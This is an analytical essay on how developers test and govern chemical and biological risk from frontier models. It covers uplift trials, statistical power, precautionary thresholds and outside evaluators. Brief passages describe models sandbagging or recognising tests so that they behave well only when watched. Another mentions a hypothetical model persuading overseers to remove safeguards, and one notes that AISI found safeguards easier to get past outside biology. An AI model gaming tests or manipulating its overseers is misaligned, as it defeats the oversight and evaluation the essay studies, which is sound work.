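*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which about half of 153 novices, chosen at random, had access to language models from mid-2025 and the rest had the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they attempted five tasks that together represent a biological workflow. The researchers registered their plans before participants started. Two funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives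 on the study's advisory board but no authority over its design.

About four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed the main set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the group with only the internet. The models gave no detectable advantage on this result, which the researchers had chosen in advance, although Gupta and colleagues note a modest benefit at intermediate stages. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

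Tests on a computer had produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models had about four times the odds of answering correctly as novices with only the internet, with accuracy of over 17 per cent compared with about 5 per cent. The two studies used different tasks and people, so they do not measure exactly how much of the advantage is lost in laboratory work. But they are a good reason not to assume that a gain on written questions, such as the one Scale found in chemistry, will carry over to practical work.

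It is unclear how far the biological laboratory result applies to chemistry. If Danzig was right that trained people can simply follow a chemical recipe, written advice might help more in chemistry than in biology, though a novice could misunderstand it and be injured. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. A chemical trial could use harmless tasks that require similar skills, as the biological trial did, and would resolve more of this uncertainty than another exam.

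AISI has some less formal evidence that models help with hands-on work. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But keener participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully, so the second finding doesn't show that the model caused the success.

### When one verdict covers chemistry and biology

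A company's announcement that a model has reached a "chemical and biological" threshold may be based mainly on evidence about biology. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against CBRN weapons because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training with such weapons. It called this a precaution and said that its tests and safeguards had concentrated first on biological weapons. One of its trials that year, which Gupta and colleagues include in their list, was mainly about biology and had 8 to 10 people in each group. Users of Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without a model.

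By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model can reach CB-1 through biology alone, and treating the threshold as reached requires less evidence than concluding that the model gives significant help.

In July 2025, an agent version of ChatGPT became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in its combined biological and chemical category, a step the company described as precautionary. Because OpenAI uses biological tests to judge the whole category, such a decision is weak evidence of how much a model helps with chemistry. Google judged Gemini 3.8 Flash unlikely to reach any of its thresholds, including for chemical weapons, but did not base this judgement on a new chemical weapons test.

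An essay on the forum LessWrong, *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, argues for assessing chemical risk separately from biological risk. Amazon's results support this, because its model earned expert-level ratings more than three times as often in chemistry as in biology and came close to material uplift only in chemistry. A developer that tested only biology and applied the result to chemistry would have missed that difference.

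Combined safeguards can also be uneven. AISI often found it much easier to get past leading models' protections with harmful requests outside biology, the field companies had defended most heavily. A model that a company treats as dangerous in both biology and chemistry may therefore be less well protected against chemical misuse than against biological misuse.

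## Whether test results are firm enough to trigger duties

Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities is inconclusive. Amazon's finding of no material uplift in chemistry does not rule out that its model could help a chemical attacker, and OpenAI or Anthropic may add safeguards as a precaution without proof that its own model could. A rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what it requires when tests don't settle the matter.

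### Ruling in and ruling out

A test result rules a capability in if it gives high confidence that the model has it, and rules it out if it gives high confidence that the model lacks it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Answering such questions is much easier than helping someone at a bench, so a model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly can't give expert help. A model that scores higher may or may not be able to, so it needs further testing.

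An easy test can therefore show that a model lacks a capability, but not that it has one. Showing that it has one requires a task about as hard as the real one, such as a trial in which novices do laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its tests can help to clear a model but cannot establish that it has reached a threshold. Leading models now do well on the easy chemistry tests, and nobody has published a large hands-on trial in chemistry, so a developer can easily end up with a model that it can neither clear nor show to be dangerous.

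### Safeguards as a precaution

Developers have usually dealt with this uncertainty by acting as if the model had reached the threshold. Proof could take months, and a hands-on trial may be out of date by the time it ends. A company can relax a safeguard later, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack.

The most recent example comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that after tests over the previous few days the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI was following its 2025 approach to biology. OpenAI paused less secure work on Astra, and 25 days after the warning it announced that the model had met the critical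 threshold. The precaution was justified in this case, and waiting for a firm result would have delayed it by almost a month.

OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology and chemistry as the point where a model gives novices meaningful help, but in practice the duties begin once OpenAI can no longer rule that help out. The gap between those two points depends on the quality of its tests. Two companies with identical rules and equally capable models could reach opposite decisions because one has a better test. Developers therefore have a reason to improve their tests, but also to prefer tests that models fail.

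An announcement such as "We treat this model as High" is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the model clearly helps novices or that nobody knows whether it does. Once every leading model is in that category, the threshold no longer distinguishes models that help a little from models that help a lot.

A legislature would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Duties might never apply if a regulator first had to show that a model could help a chemical attacker, but they would apply to nearly every leading model if the developer had to rule this out to be exempt.

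### What a study of Amazon's size can miss

A study can fail to find a real effect because it has too few participants. The chance that it will detect an effect of a given size is its statistical power. In the chemical part of the Amazon study, 45 people wrote new plans with the model and 92 without it. Suppose that experts score the plans from 0 to 100, that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the researchers make 20 comparisons. The standard deviation and the number of comparisons are assumptions. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the difference between the two averages, is then:

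20 × √(1/45 + 1/92) = 3.64 points

Without any correction, the usual 5 per cent test requires an observed gain of at least 7.1 points (1.96 × 3.64). If the model's true gain is 10 points, about 78 per cent of such studies would reach that threshold.

With 20 independent comparisons, a useless model would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one uncorrected test by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by lowering the 5 per cent limit to 0.25 per cent for each comparison. The observed gain then has to reach 3.02 × 3.64, or 11.0 points. If the real gain were 10 points, only about 39 per cent of studies would detect it.

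The result is sensitive to the assumed standard deviation. The power after correction would be 74 per cent at 15 points and 21 per cent at 25 points. Gupta and colleagues also used a test based on ranks instead of averages, so the calculation is only a guide to their study.

The other rules also affect statistical power. One requires an observed gain of at least 10 per cent of the scale, which a true gain of exactly 10 points would reach only half the time. After correction, this rule makes no difference here, because significance already requires a gain of 11.0 points. The same measure must then pass for revised plans too, which further lowers the chance of passing. But only one measure has to pass, so a model that improved many parts of a plan would have several chances.

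It is more informative to look at the range of true gains that a result leaves open. Under the same assumptions, and without correction, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 7.1 points on either side of the observed gain:

| Observed gain (invented) | Range for the true gain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −5 to 9 | Rules out a gain of 10 points |
| 6 points | −1 to 13 | Settles nothing |
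| 18 points | 11 to 25 | Rules in a gain of at least 10 points |

A developer could describe either of the first two results as "no material uplift", but only the first is reassuring.

With about twice as many people, 89 with the model and 182 without, Amazon could have reached 80 per cent power after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers need fewer people if they name one main measure in advance, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial, because a single comparison needs no correction. However, they then have to choose the right measure.

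### Weak effort and models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly on a test because testers did not bring out its full ability, which researchers call weak elicitation. Weak elicitation mainly undermines claims that a model lacks a capability, because a model that succeeds has the ability however little effort the testers made.

OpenAI says it tests models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software and in versions that hardly ever refuse. If it plans to release the weights, it may train the model further first, since outsiders could do the same. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google notes that other people may put significantly more effort into bringing out a capability than it puts into assessing the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating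 models as a common feature of company policies. Outsiders would find this intention hard to check, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that some companies have published results only for models with safeguards already in place.

A more recent problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI calls it "sandbagging" when a model responds to a test significantly differently from how it performs in real conditions. Its policy is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to base the decision on a cautious estimate of the most the model could do. OpenAI says it gave several external testing organisations direct access to models' written reasoning so they could look for signs of sandbagging.

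A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is probably a bigger problem for measuring manipulation than for measuring chemical ability. Chemistry tests are meant to measure the most a model can do, and testers can partly make up for a model that underperforms by trying harder to draw out its ability or by estimating cautiously. Tests of a model's propensity to manipulate are meant to measure how it behaves when it detects no test. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could still manipulate customers, so a developer has to compare the test result with real conversations after release.

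### Companies that judge their own results

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI sets in advance which scores count as warnings, but it bases the final decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets staff disregard a faulty test, though it also makes inconvenient results easier to explain away.

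Google has similar freedom. If a model reaches an alert level but Google judges that it is still far from the real threshold, Google may respond by changing the alert level. That could be reasonable if the first level was badly chosen, but outsiders can't tell whether it was, because Google's model cards don't state the levels.

McCaslin and colleagues cite other industries in which companies misled the public about safety, including the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI companies of this. OpenAI's announcement about Astra and Amazon's announcement about radiological weapons both went against the companies' commercial interests. But outsiders can't know how many unwelcome results companies have withheld. Honest mistakes are also likely, because staff often run and review these tests under severe time pressure before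 a release.

### Reports that outsiders cannot compare

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM so that readers could at least see how a developer had reached its conclusion. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, in six groups:

- how a test relates to a threat
- how testers built and graded it
- how they tried to bring out the model's ability
- how the model performed
- what people score on the same test
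- how the developer interpreted the results.

It also asks developers to say which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether they chose those scores beforehand, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, fully described how testers had tried to bring out the model's ability, or specified what would disprove its conclusions. Counting only the best-documented test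 in each report, Google's at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria and OpenAI's met 11 of 20.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model chose one right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required the models to identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The first version was probably too easy to reveal the improvement. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, it was ahead of them on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

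Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. The standard measures only how well a company reports a test, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test or a dangerous model. It covers benchmarks but not uplift trials, which matter more in chemistry. Studies were still hard to compare in 2026, when Gupta and colleagues cited differences between them as a reason for proposing their own rules.

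### Clauses on rival models

OpenAI's and Google's own rules let them consider what other companies' models already allow. Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, it must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is equally dangerous and share information showing that its own protection is still stronger. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, even when OpenAI isn't relaxing them in response to a rival. Google considers rival models as one of several factors and doesn't promise to announce a change or to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

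The marginal-risk objection supports such clauses. If anyone can download a model that gives the same chemical help without refusing, strict filters on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience chemists and teachers, some of whom might switch to the less careful company's model.

One company's weaker safeguards could lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose that company A blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous chemical requests, and company B releases an equally capable model that blocks 70. A can drop to 75 and still be more protective than B. Company C then releases a model that blocks 65 and argues that it adds little to the risk from B, so A drops to 70. Each company may be right about its own step, but after two releases even the most careful companies let through 30 of every 100 dangerous requests, six times as many as A did at first.

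OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether the condition is met. The company may also have to rely on weak evidence that the two models are equally dangerous, since a small study can easily miss a difference between them.

The argument for adjusting to a rival's model is strong if the weights are public, because the danger is then permanent. But if the rival runs the model itself, it could improve its filters the following week, and OpenAI's clause does not require OpenAI to restore its own safeguards in response. California's law is stricter in one respect, because a developer cannot exclude a risk by pointing to information available only from another company's chatbot.

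Such a clause is less convincing for persuasion, because a manipulative model in an app with 500 million users adds a great deal of risk even if a little-used rival is just as manipulative. Google does list the scale of a release among its factors, which could cover such cases.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm means that a developer restricts a model that wasn't dangerous. A miss means that it releases a dangerous model without enough protection. How much proof a rule should require depends on which mistake costs more. Safeguards are worth having if:

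probability that the model is dangerous × harm they would prevent > cost of the safeguards

Suppose, using invented figures in arbitrary units, that chemical safeguards do 1 unit of harm through refusals and identity checks, and would prevent 50 units if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent. Suppose also that limits on persuasion do 5 units of harm, because they also weaken teaching, selling and lawful political speech, and would prevent 10 units if the model is dangerous. They are worth having only if the probability of danger is above 50 per cent.

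The real values are unknown, but they plausibly differ in this direction. Google says a leaked model could be highly damaging because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, whereas it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly. This supports adding chemical safeguards when a developer can't rule out a capability, and requiring firmer evidence before limiting persuasion.

The usual statistical rules guard more against false alarms than against missed effects. In the Amazon example, the correction keeps the risk of any false alarm to about 5 per cent but allows a 61 per cent risk of missing a 10-point gain. Although sensible for a scientific claim, that balance is poor for a warning about chemical weapons. A developer could instead use a lenient test to trigger temporary safeguards and a strict one to decide whether to keep them. Gupta and colleagues similarly want evaluators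 to separate screening signals from confirmed findings.

The right balance between misses and false alarms also depends on the duty. Requiring a developer to test for manipulation and publish the results is a small burden, so weak evidence can justify it. A miss would do much more harm if the model could persuade its own overseers to remove other safeguards. For chemistry, false alarms do more harm when the duty is to keep weights private, since small firms and researchers lose the model altogether. Frequent false alarms could also lead staff and officials to ignore the next warning.

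### Remedies and how far they are in force

Companies already set thresholds in advance and use early-warning margins, but they mostly decide the rules themselves. OpenAI fixes its warning scores before testing and says it allows for safety margins. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert levels if progress is too fast. Neither policy requires the company to publish these numbers before testing, though doing so would make them harder to change after a bad result.

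A safety case could expose weak evidence because the developer must set out its reasoning. Google requires one at its critical level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on methods from safety-critical industries and works through an example that includes CBRN capabilities. OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards, but the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

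Outsiders can also compare the policies, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did by assessing 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks critics should focus less on early policies' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. He argues that mature methods could take decades to develop, so companies should start with imperfect ones. This is a good reason to begin with duties that are easy to reverse, but a weaker defence of a policy that a company has loosened.

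Outside evaluators could address the problem of companies judging themselves, but not the problem of small studies. OpenAI has let some evaluators test models with and without safeguards and has asked others to review its methods, but its policies don't guarantee this. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises third-party tests of capabilities only when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and the tests are "available and feasible". The newer framework says the company "may" seek outside advice.

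In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed that evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

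Implementation has been slower. According to a CNBC report from October that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, it was still undecided who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. OpenAI was still finalising contracts. It had also dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The White House accord encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but does not require it.
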